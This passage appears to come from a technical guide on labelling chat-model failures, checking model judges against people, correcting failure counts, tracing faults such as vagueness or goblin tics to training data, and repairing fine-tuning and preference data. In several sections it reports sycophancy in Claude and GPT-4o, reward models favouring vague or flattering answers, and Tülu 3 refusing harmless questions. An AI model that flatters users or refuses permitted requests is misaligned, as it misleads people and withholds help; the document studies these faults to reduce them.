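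The artificial test only required models to recognise the same complaint in different words. Real notes can be harder to group because the right group sometimes depends on what the team wants to repair, as with "explains what a boiler is". In one of the real tasks, rewriting toxic sentences politely, the person counted 7 sentences left toxic and 6 refusals, while GPT-4o counted 12 left toxic and 2 refusals. These two failures need different training examples, so it is worth reading some responses from each group before acting on the counts.

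### Applying a fixed codebook

With a written codebook, models often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviours, agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between a model judge and human annotators, and 0.76 between humans. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), which tested responses to people in suicidal crises, agreement was 0.73 between a panel of three models and clinicians, and 0.64 between clinicians.

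An overall kappa can be high even when annotators agree no better than chance on each label. In DistressBench, responses met about 5% of the criteria on disclaimers and about 90% of those on not moralising. Suppose two annotators judged equal numbers of these two kinds of criteria, ticking each kind at random at its usual rate. Their kappa would be 0 on each kind but 0.72 on the pooled answers, because both would tick one kind often and the other rarely.

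How well a model agrees with people varies widely from label to label. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), which concerned users with psychosis, the average kappa between a model and the human consensus was 0.66, but kappas for single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models refuse, the model judge agreed well with people on whether a response refused and whether it referred the user elsewhere. It agreed less on relevance and psychological grounding, where the kappas between the two human annotators were only 0.29 and 0.20.

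Models sometimes agree with people more about tone than about other labels. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), models and people had a kappa of 0.75 on whether tone and style suited the user, and between 0.03 and 0.46 on the other dimensions. But in the study with the copy-editors, reasoning models could not reliably identify "slop". A team therefore has to check how well a model does on each of the team's own labels.

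A judge can have nearly the same kappa with a person as two people have with each other and still mislabel many responses that people agree on. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge sorted responses into four types by what happened to a claim after a user challenged it. Its kappa with a person was 0.52, and the kappa between two people was 0.54. On the responses where both people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so its errors weren't limited to responses that people found hard to label. When the researchers reduced the four types to whether the claim was kept or dropped, the match rose to 85.2%, which is another reason to use yes-or-no labels.

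### A second pass over the labels

A model can also do well in testing and then mislabel the real data. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o apply six labels to 3,149 emails in which members of a software foundation discussed whether projects were succeeding. People, not models, wrote the emails, and nobody trained a model on the labels. GPT-4o did well on a test set that the researchers had deliberately filled with emails that fit the labels. But when one researcher checked 60 of the emails it had flagged for each label in the full collection, up to about half of the flags for a label were wrong.

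The model made some errors by ignoring exclusions in the codebook. It made others by applying a criterion's label to emails that discussed the criterion but didn't use it to judge the project. A model looking for flattery could make the same mistake by flagging a response that advises a tenant not to flatter the landlord.

The researchers described both errors in a new prompt and had GPT-4o review its own flags for the four worst labels. They gave it the email, the label's definition and its original reasons, and told it to remove a label only if none of those reasons held up.

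| Label | False alarms among flagged emails | Kappa before second pass | Kappa after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Technical and market | 47% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The second pass adds little work because it covers only flagged text, but it can't find cases that the first pass missed. The gains may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers calculated the final kappas on 150 new emails plus the ones they had used to learn which errors to describe.

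### Correcting the machine's count

If people label a small sample that the model has also labelled, its mistakes there can be used to correct its count for the rest. Two rates are needed. Sensitivity is the share of truly vague responses that the model flags, and specificity is the share of the other responses that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share then mixes true and false alarms:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{prevalence} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\text{prevalence})(1-\text{specificity})$$

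Solving for prevalence gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for model judges:

$$\text{true prevalence} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

Suppose a model flags 20% of responses as vague, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The estimated true share of vague responses is (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14%. Out of 1,000 responses, about 143 would be vague. The model would flag 114 of those and 86 of the other 857, for a total of 200.

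The formula is of little use for rare failures. With a specificity of 0.9, the model flags 10% of responses even if none has the fault. If it happened to flag 8%, the estimated prevalence would be about −3%.

The two rates are estimates, so their uncertainty carries over into the result. Suppose they came from 100 hand-labelled responses, about 14 of them vague, and the model labelled 10,000. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend would run from about 5% to 24%. The 100 human labels alone would give about 9% to 22%, so using the model this way makes the estimate less precise.

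### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method, called prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the same labels. It measures the model's average error on the hand-labelled responses and subtracts it from the model's overall count:

$$\text{true prevalence} \approx \text{flagged share overall} - (\text{model's share} - \text{people's share})_{\text{hand-labelled}}$$

If the model flags 20% of all responses, but flags 19 of 100 hand-labelled responses where people flag 14, it flags 5 percentage points too many, and the corrected estimate is 15%. The method also works for scores. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, its estimates vary less than those from the Rogan–Gladen formula. A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

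Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1-\rho^2(1-m/N)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of hand-labelled responses, $N$ is the total, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. In the vagueness example, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so having the model label the other 9,900 responses helps about as much as having people label another 59, which would raise the number of human labels from 100 to 159. The model in this example is not an unusually bad judge, since its kappa with people would be 0.6.

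Arawjo advises hand-labelling at least 30 randomly chosen responses for each model being compared. The judge's prompt should be adjusted using different responses. Otherwise the judge will match the hand labels unusually well, and the correction will be too small.

The correction is necessary even when agreement looks excellent. In one of Arawjo's simulations, a test based on a judge with a kappa of 0.81 found a difference between two identical conditions about 37% of the time, when it should have been 5%. This can happen when a judge's errors are all in the same direction. In another demonstration, a student adds style rules to make a model's feedback shorter and plainer, but the judge is biased towards long text and detects no improvement.

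### Comparing models before and after retraining

A judge's error rates can change when the model it is judging changes. Suppose retraining cuts the share of responses that are truly vague from 14% to 7%, but the new model writes short letters that the judge often mistakes for vague ones, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.8. The judge would now flag 24% of responses. Correcting that figure with the old error rates gives 20%, so vagueness would appear to have risen even though it had halved.

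Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found in real data that a judge's error rates can differ greatly between models. One judge marked two models' answers to the same biology questions. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for pure guessing, was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one comparison, applying one model's error rates to both models ranked the worse one ahead with high confidence. People therefore need to label a fresh sample from the retrained model as well as one from the original.

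### Scale, consistency and shared faults

Using models makes the most sense when there are many responses. Chirkova and colleagues' models took 2 to 30 minutes for work that took people one to six hours per task. But a person can write the notes for a first batch of 100 chat responses in about an hour, and learns what the failures look like by doing it.

A model is also useful for finding examples. In the vagueness case, about 57 of every 100 responses the model flagged would really be vague, compared with 14 of every 100 chosen at random, so someone collecting vague responses to study would find them four times as fast.

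Models don't get tired, and Dunivin and colleagues point out that people reading long passages sometimes miss things that a model catches. But a model that mistakes a clause of sympathy for a needless apology may do so throughout a set of 10,000 responses, and labelling more responses won't average the error out. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings had an average correlation of 0.97, so the researchers could not attribute the model judges' disagreement with those people to human inconsistency.

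The more serious objection is that models share the faults they are supposed to find, since model judges tend to favour vague and flattering answers. They can also be too strict, so a team can't assume which way its own judge is biased. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a model judge marked 38% of GPT-4o's answers wrong while people marked 28% wrong, partly because the model rejected correct answers that lacked detail.

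In Dunivin and colleagues' second pass, GPT-4o found many of its own errors once people had told it what to look for, which suggests that the problem can sometimes be fixed. This supports Husain and Shankar's recommendation that people define the failures and a model search for more cases.

People who review a model's labels may also become more likely to agree with them. The researcher who checked the emails had read GPT-4o's reasons, which could have influenced the verdicts, according to the study. The same influence on a hand-labelled sample would make the model look more accurate than it is, so the correction would be too small and the interval too narrow. People should therefore label that sample before they see what the model flagged.

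## How is a recurring failure traced to its cause?

A count of labels shows how often a model fails in a particular way, but not why. In the invented boiler example, 34 of 100 responses were vague. The tenants may have given too little detail, or the model may have had a hidden instruction to be brief. The model may also have learned to be vague from training examples full of tips, or from a reward model that scored broad answers highly. Only the last two causes require new training data, and the data needed is different for each.

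Sometimes the cause is outside the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched the logs of 58 failed runs by a team of agents. In 26 of them, a model provider's content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent wrote. In 21 of 25 such runs, human annotators had earlier blamed an agent other than the one that was shut down. That agent may have made mistakes too, but retraining it would not have stopped the filter from shutting down the agent in charge.

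### Breaking down the count

The easiest next step is to find out where the failure happens most. Suppose 40 of the 100 tenants asked for wording and 60 asked for information, such as how long a landlord has to make a repair. If 28 of the first group and 6 of the second got vague responses, the rates are 70% and 10%. The 95% intervals, about 55–82% and 5–20%, don't overlap, so the difference is clear even in a sample this small. The failure happens mostly when someone asks the model to write something and it gives advice about writing instead, which narrows the search to training examples where a user asks for a draft.

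A team can also split the count by user settings, such as a chosen personality or language, but five settings would leave only about eight requests for wording in each group. With several groups that small, one is likely to look bad by chance.

Total failure counts are only comparable between model versions if both answered the same mix of prompts. If 60 of next month's 100 tenants ask for wording, a model that hasn't changed will give about 46 vague responses instead of 34. If the versions answered different prompts, the team should compare them separately on each type of prompt.

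Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a breakdown of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. It found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic decided to work on relationships, the topic with the most sycophantic conversations. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total, so they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

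Anthropic then looked for a reason. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% elsewhere, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. This sounds like an explanation, but it covers very little of the gap. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, six percentage points more of it would add 0.06 × 9, or about half a point of sycophancy. Relationships were about 18 points worse than the other topics. Pushback may be harder to resist when it concerns a relationship, and Anthropic also thinks that hearing only one side of the story makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral. (It used these patterns to write training scenarios for later models, which were less sycophantic, but it makes no claim about how much the scenarios contributed.)

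The most common failure may not be the most damaging. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), experts checked and corrected error labels that models had proposed for 2,790 runs of agents that research questions online. Gaps in evidence were the most frequent error, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with any of several rarer errors, such as a missed check. Searching produced many errors mostly because the agents did so much of it. The error rate per step was much higher when they made decisions or wrote final answers. The study did not train a model on the labels.

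For chat responses, a team could weight each case by its possible harm, say 1 if it wastes a tenant's time, 5 if it could cost money and 25 if it could get someone hurt. Suppose the 34 vague responses include nine that could cost money and one generic answer about a smell of gas. They total 24 + 45 + 25, or 94. Five off-context responses, three that could cost money and two that could get someone hurt, total 65. Vague responses are almost seven times as common, but their weighted total is only about one and a half times as high. The result depends heavily on the weights, and one more dangerous response would add 25 points. It is safer to deal with dangerous cases individually and use the weights to rank the rest.

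### The contrast set

Annotators also use the same codebook to label a contrast set, made up of responses judged good overall, to see whether good responses have the same faults. In the earlier invented example, 60% of the responses that users disliked were vague, compared with 8% of the others, so vagueness could help explain the dislike. If 10% of both groups contained a needless apology, apologies would not explain the dislike. Removing them might still be worthwhile, but it probably wouldn't turn many disliked responses into liked ones.

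*MASIF* (2026), a study of teams of agents, covers faults that do not stop a run, such as a needless action or an invented fact. At least one such fault appeared in 75.2% of failed runs but also in 54.3% of successful runs, so the first figure does not show that these faults explain most of the failures. By the published counts, 89% of the runs with such a fault failed, as did 77% of the runs without one. The share of successful runs with errors also depends a great deal on what the labeller counts as an error. It was 36.9% in the study of research agents and 91.2% in Pitre and colleagues' debates.

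The good and bad responses should answer similar prompts. If the good ones mostly answer requests for information and the bad ones mostly answer requests for wording, almost any difference between the two kinds of task will look like a cause of failure. Comparing several responses to the same prompt works best. Mixing the two sets before labelling also helps, because an annotator who knows a response was disliked will look harder for something wrong with it.

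### Five possible causes of vagueness

Even a fault that clearly separates bad responses from good ones can have several causes. These are the main candidates for "vague", where "system instruction" means text that the developer puts before every conversation.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Add the missing details and ask again | The response becomes specific |
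| System instruction | Remove its lines one at a time | Vagueness falls when a particular line goes |
| Missing knowledge | Ask directly for the fact the response needed, in several wordings | The model gets it wrong every time |
| SFT examples | Find similar training responses and retrain without them | The retrained model is less vague |
| Reward that favours breadth | Have the reward model score a broad and a specific response to the same prompt | It prefers the broad one more often than people do |

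The first three checks need no training and take an afternoon, so it makes sense to start with them.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a decline in quality whose causes lay outside the training data. Users of its coding tool complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic eventually found that it had lowered the default for how long the model thinks, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction limiting most final responses to 100 words. Each change affected different users at different times, so together the complaints looked like a vague, general decline. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the length instruction. Anthropic discovered its effect by removing lines from the system instructions and running a wider set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop.

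The check on system instructions can mislead, because an instruction can also hide a fault learned in training. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used models to search for strange behaviour in other models and found much less of it in Claude when they included Anthropic's published system instructions. So if a new instruction fixes vagueness, the old instruction didn't necessarily cause it.

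Murray and colleagues also show why it helps to ask for the same fact in several ways. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. It also rejected "Is this true: 2+5=7?" all 20 times but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The model knew the sum, so adding more arithmetic to its training data would have been the wrong fix. Likewise, if a model gives tips when asked for a complaint letter but can say what the letter should contain, the cause isn't a lack of knowledge.

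When checking rewards, a developer who combines several should test each one separately. OpenAI said in a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that the user ratings behind GPT-4o's sycophantic update had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal. A reward can therefore contribute to a fault when its influence weakens, even if nobody has changed what it rewards.

### Searching the SFT examples

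Murray and colleagues traced several faults in Tülu 3, whose developers have published its training data. They found some of the causes with only a keyword search. For example, the model refused harmless questions about the iPhone 13, and the SFT data contained several examples of refusing to give technical details of that phone. Another fault came from bad examples. The model sometimes answered simple questions with fiction, and one response in the training data answered a question about how to get a child excited about reading by starting a story about a boy called Alex.

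A keyword search can't find vague responses, so the researchers built a tool that searches by description. They had a model write ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training response. The tool finds the 1,000 response descriptions most similar to a bad response, then counts which features the matching prompts share. When Tülu 3 wrote unrequested code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from prompts with very formal vocabulary. About 85% of the training examples containing "elucidate" came from a single coding dataset, so the model had apparently learned to treat fancy words as a request for code.

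A match like this is only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues tested two of their explanations by retraining models on altered data. Tülu 3 often ended its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", as did 93% of the matching training examples. Models trained on the same examples without the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. The second test involved about 250 training examples that correct false premises, such as the one in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned to deny true premises as well, and claimed that Benjamin Franklin did not invent the lightning rod. Removing some of these examples made the false denials rarer, as did adding examples that accept true premises. Every version of the model still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

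These experiments changed only the SFT data and didn't repeat the later stages of training. In Tülu 3 itself, preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some of the learned habits and weakened others, and the researchers could not predict which. Other methods use the model's internal calculations to trace a response to individual training examples, but existing ones struggle with models as large as today's, according to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025).

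If a developer has kept a copy of the model from each stage of training, comparing the copies can show when a fault appeared. But the average failure rate alone may hide the effect of later stages. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how readily 741 existing copies from 30 lines of models gave in to a user's opinion. Most lines already gave in before post-training, but SFT and preference training mostly determined which questions a released model gave in on. For one version of Tülu 3, using the copy saved after preference training to predict those questions removed 85% of the remaining error, while using a different model built on the same base removed only 19%. A team comparing stages should therefore record which prompts get vague responses as well as how many do.

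### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one fault from users' complaints to the training data. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in responses asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

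OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming, since a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. A raw count also includes ordinary uses, such as answers about fantasy games. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends comparing a model's text with other writing for a similar purpose and audience.

The number of goblins rose further with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI broke the count down by user setting. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. To compare the rates, divide each group's share of mentions by its share of responses:

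$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx \frac{26.7}{0.34} \approx 78$$

Responses written with the Nerdy setting mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The setting's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training was strengthening the habit.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then compared responses written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creatures higher. A reward unaffected by these words would have favoured those responses in about half of the datasets.

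This didn't explain the remaining third of goblin mentions, which appeared outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI tracked mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instruction, although the reward applied only with it. It then searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing the two words. OpenAI attributes the spread to a loop in which the reward favoured playful responses, some of which mentioned goblins, and developers reused some of the model's responses as SFT examples, which made the next model even more likely to mention goblins.

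OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It doesn't report retraining a model with only the reward changed, so its evidence for the loop is weaker than that from Murray and colleagues' experiments. GPT-5.5, which started training before OpenAI found the cause, provides some support for the loop. That model never offered the Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so the Nerdy instruction can't have been the whole cause.

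The investigation was possible largely because a word search can count uses of "goblin". Someone still had to read the results, and found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. Most tone faults have no such word, so no search will find every condescending or overfamiliar sentence. Users had complained about overfamiliarity, but OpenAI explains only the goblins and doesn't report whether the model became any less overfamiliar.

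### Testing reward models for vagueness

When a word search can't find a fault, researchers can write two versions of a response that differ only in that fault and see which one the reward model prefers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features: length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, so any side effects of rewriting should be present in both. For vagueness, one version touched on many aspects of the question without detail, while the other covered one aspect in depth at about the same length.

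The researchers collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority. Crowd workers judged four features. Three of the researchers judged vagueness, because those questions were about research on language technology. They may have recognised the vague versions, since they knew what the study was for.

Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, chose the vague version about 61% of the time. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the vagueness pairs, slightly worse than chance, and about as often on the jargon pairs. On the list pairs they disagreed only 12.6% of the time, because people liked lists too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer, high-quality reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist.

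Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source in 2,500 of the preference pairs used to train the models. When only one of the two responses contained a list, annotators had preferred it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Across the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with being chosen by people on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with being chosen by the reward models. The researchers suggest that the models learned strong preferences from slight imbalances in the training data.

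That may be right, but these links to the training data are all correlational, since nobody removed the imbalance and trained a new reward model to see whether the bias disappeared. The links also fit some features better than others. The largest imbalance the paper reports was for lists, where the models agreed with people most. The paper gives no such figure for vagueness. Vagueness correlated with people's choices about as strongly in the training pairs as in the rewritten pairs, and in the rewritten pairs people chose the vague version much less often than the models did. The training preferences therefore don't obviously explain why the models favor vague responses.

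An imbalance may also be reasonable in some contexts, since bullet points suit a shopping list but not a letter of condolence. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) therefore groups responses by topic and checks whether the preference labels favour a feature within each group. It keeps only the effects that have the same direction in two separate halves of the data.

To repair the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the fault. They had GPT-4o rewrite the losing response to add the fault, and kept the other response as the winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, plus 250 ordinary pairs for lists and jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the second column.

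| Feature | Change in how often the models chose the exaggerated version | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to +11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to +18.7) |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to +14.9) |

Disagreement between the models and people clearly fell for vagueness and jargon, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. Disagreement rose slightly for sycophancy and lists, but this could be chance. The researchers attribute the rises to overcorrection, because the original models had chosen flattering responses less often than people did and lists about as often. But the GPT-4o update showed that matching people's choices is a doubtful goal for flattery.

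The large gain on vagueness may not carry over fully to vague text from other sources. GPT-4o wrote both the counterexamples and the test pairs, using the same instructions for making a response vague, so the reward models may partly have learned to detect GPT-4o's style of vagueness. The vague response in each new training pair was also a rewrite of one that had already lost, so vagueness was not the only basis for scoring it lower. The researchers compared the repaired models only with the originals, not with models given the same amount of ordinary preference data. *RewardExplainer* (2026), a later study that also repaired biases in reward models, included that comparison.

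A successful repair also doesn't prove the diagnosis, because counterexamples can teach a reward model to score vague responses lower no matter where it learned to score them highly. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained only reward models and did not use them to train a chat model, so their study can't show whether a chat model would then write a tenant a letter instead of giving five tips.

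## How do labelled failures change the fine-tuning data?

If a failure seems to come from the training data, a team can remove examples, change how often a phrase occurs, rewrite responses or add new ones. It can also make preference pairs, or train a model on the labels to score far more text than people could read. Which change works best depends on the failure.

### Removing examples

Removal works for a fault that the model learned from bad examples, as long as plenty of good examples of the same kind remain. Removal is easiest when a program can find the fault, as when OpenAI filtered out creature words. Models also wrote most of the fine-tuning data for Meta's Llama 3 in 2024. In early rounds, their responses contained too many emojis and exclamation marks, so Meta wrote rules to delete or alter those responses.

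A filter can also remove examples the model needs. For programming, Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 give each response one point for correct code and one for good style. At first, Meta kept only responses with both points. Test scores fell because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of examples with difficult prompts. Meta recovered the loss by revising responses to some of the hardest prompts until they passed the filter.

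Similarly, if most of the vague training responses answer requests for advice, deleting them all could leave the model with few examples of giving advice. Counting how many examples of each prompt type would be removed can reveal this problem before anything is deleted. If a type would nearly disappear, its responses need rewriting instead.

### Rebalancing overused phrases

Apologies are harder to handle than emojis because some are appropriate. Meta found Llama 3's tone too apologetic, so it looked for overused phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I apologize" and adjusted the share of training examples that contained them. Meta doesn't say what share it chose or how much the apologies decreased, so this shows only that a large developer uses the method.

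One way to choose what share of the apologies to keep is to read a sample of them. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 training responses contain an apology, and annotators find that 25 of a random 100 apologies are justified, for instance because the model is correcting its own mistake. Then about 300 of the 1,200 should stay. In the other 900 responses, it is better to cut only the apology than to delete the whole response, because many of the answers are good.

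Searching for specific phrases misses apologies that are worded differently. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of distressed-sounding responses from Google's Gemma models, used Claude Sonnet to reword responses without changing their meaning or tone. "I apologize for repeatedly failing to find the solution" became "I'm sorry for continually being unable to discover the answer". A model trained on data without one phrase may use another, so people should read the trained model's responses and count every apology, however it is worded.

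### Rewriting responses

When a response has useful content but part of the text is faulty, the natural fix is to rewrite it. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, collected a large set of such rewrites from professional writers. The texts were fiction, travel and food writing, personal essays and advice, so they differ a good deal from answers to tenants.

Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs and described each fault in their own words. Their roughly 1,600 edits had 50 labels, which the researchers merged into seven categories, keeping only those that at least four writers had raised. Eighteen writers then used the categories to edit 1,057 paragraphs by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They made 8,035 edits and labelled only ten of them "other".

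| Category | Typical fault | Share of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | "Seemed to amplify" where "amplified" would do | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | A long sentence that should be two | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | Explaining what the reader can already infer | 18% |
| Cliché | A realisation that settles "like a heavy blanket" | 17% |
| Purple prose | Ornate description that conveys little | 17% for these three together |
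| Lack of specificity and detail | A generality where the reader needs a detail | |
| Tense inconsistency | A shift between past and present | |

The writers also scored each paragraph from 1 to 10. Paragraphs scored 2 needed 10.2 edits on average, and those scored 10 needed 2.4. But the number of edits for lack of specificity and the number for needless exposition hardly changed with the score. Keeping only high-scoring examples would therefore do little to remove either fault from training data.

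Three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. The overlap between the passages they chose was 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match, and it fell to 0.23 when the category also had to match. There was a similar gap in the study of "slop".

The researchers then tested whether models could do the editing with prompts alone. They gave a model examples of the writers' edits, and it marked the faulty passages in a new paragraph and rewrote each one using 25 examples from the same category of fault. Twelve of the writers ranked three versions of each of 200 paragraphs without knowing which was which, with three writers judging each set. Writers' edits had an average rank of about 1.5, models' edits 2.0 and the originals 2.5. The models' edits ranked equally well whether the model or the writers had marked the faulty passages, so the rewriting seems to have been the weaker step.

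Models were worst at adding detail, which is the repair for vagueness. One model, asked to improve a description of a man who seemed to embody the city's frustrations, gave him eyes that were "a deep well of anger and desperation" and a face like a map of the city's corruption. This made the sentence longer but hardly more specific. A fiction writer can invent a better detail, but an invented date in a complaint letter is a false statement, so any detail added to a training response has to come from the prompt or a reliable source.

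Models can also introduce new habits when they rewrite responses. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in text that models had edited as in human writing, and "consequently" 21 times as often. Fine-tuning on several thousand rewritten responses could teach a model those words in place of the apologies. Good responses may also gain little from rewriting. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), most of the benefit of model editing went to the lowest-scoring abstracts. It therefore makes sense to rewrite only the responses with a labelled fault.

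### Adding examples for weak prompt types

Some failures come from a gap in the data, which can only be filled by adding examples, not by deleting or rewording existing ones. For example, Llama 3 was worse at programming in TypeScript and PHP than in Python. Meta had the model translate existing examples into the less common languages and kept the translations that passed automatic checks. Performance in those languages improved significantly.

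New examples of advice, such as help with a complaint letter, are harder to check than code, which can be run through a compiler. They are also slow to write by hand. Researchers needed about 15 minutes per answer for one set of questions and answers. Meta instead generated between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt and used a reward model to choose the best. In later rounds, it added instructions about tone, style and format when generating the responses. A small team could do the same with an instruction such as "ask for any missing fact that would change the advice", then leave the instruction out of the saved training example.

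The method depends on the reward model. If that model gives vague responses higher scores, as the reward models in the previous section did, the highest-scoring of the 30 responses could be the vaguest.

A model can also learn too broad a lesson from new examples, as happened with Tülu 3's corrections of false premises. Meta took a similar risk when it tried to reduce made-up facts. It found questions that Llama 3 repeatedly answered with confident errors, and added training examples in which the model declined to answer them. A team that did this would need to track how often the model refuses needlessly.

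### Preference pairs from edited responses

Preference pairs are useful when a model keeps a bad habit after learning the alternative, because they mark the bad response as worse, which SFT examples don't do.

Developers usually make pairs from two model responses. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that both responses may have the same fault, but the annotator still has to choose one. They propose pairing a response with its edited version instead, because the two differ mainly in the fault and its repair. Meta collected some data of this kind for Llama 3 by asking annotators to improve the response they preferred, so some prompts had three ranked responses, with the edited one ranked first.

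Direct preference optimization, the method that trains on pairs without a reward model, compares how the probabilities of the two responses have changed since training began. If $P_0$ is a response's probability at the start and $P$ its probability now, the quantity that matters is

$$g = \ln\frac{P(\text{good})}{P_0(\text{good})} - \ln\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P_0(\text{bad})}$$

and training minimises

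$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta g}}$$

where $\beta$ is a constant, which Meta set to 0.1. Training therefore pushes $g$ up, but $g$ can rise even if the good response becomes less likely. Suppose its probability halves while the bad one's falls to a tenth. Then $g$ rises from 0 to about 1.6, and the training counts this as progress, although the model is now less likely to write the good letter. To prevent this, Meta added a second term that directly rewards a high probability for the good response.

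The model may also learn from unintended differences between the responses in a pair. If every edit makes a response shorter, the pairs train the model to be brief as well as to avoid the labelled failure. A team should check whether length, lists or an opening phrase predicts the preferred response across the whole set, and add pairs that break any such pattern.

### LaMDA's filter

A model trained to predict labels can apply them to text that no annotator has read. Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chat model, to collect quality labels, and another 8,000 to collect safety labels. Five people judged whether each reply in the quality conversations was sensible, specific and interesting, and a label counted if at least three agreed. Thoppilan and colleagues then fine-tuned LaMDA to predict the labels. Each training example consisted of the conversation so far,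 a reply, the name of one quality and a rating of 1 or 0.

They used the predictions in two ways. During a conversation, LaMDA generated several candidate replies, and the system discarded those with a low safety score and ranked the rest by

$$3P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

The researchers also scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pretraining data, kept the best 800,000 and fine-tuned LaMDA to write replies like them. They had used a few thousand labelled conversations to build a much larger training set. Crowd workers judged the results on separate test conversations.

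| Share of replies judged… | Largest model before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning for quality and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% |
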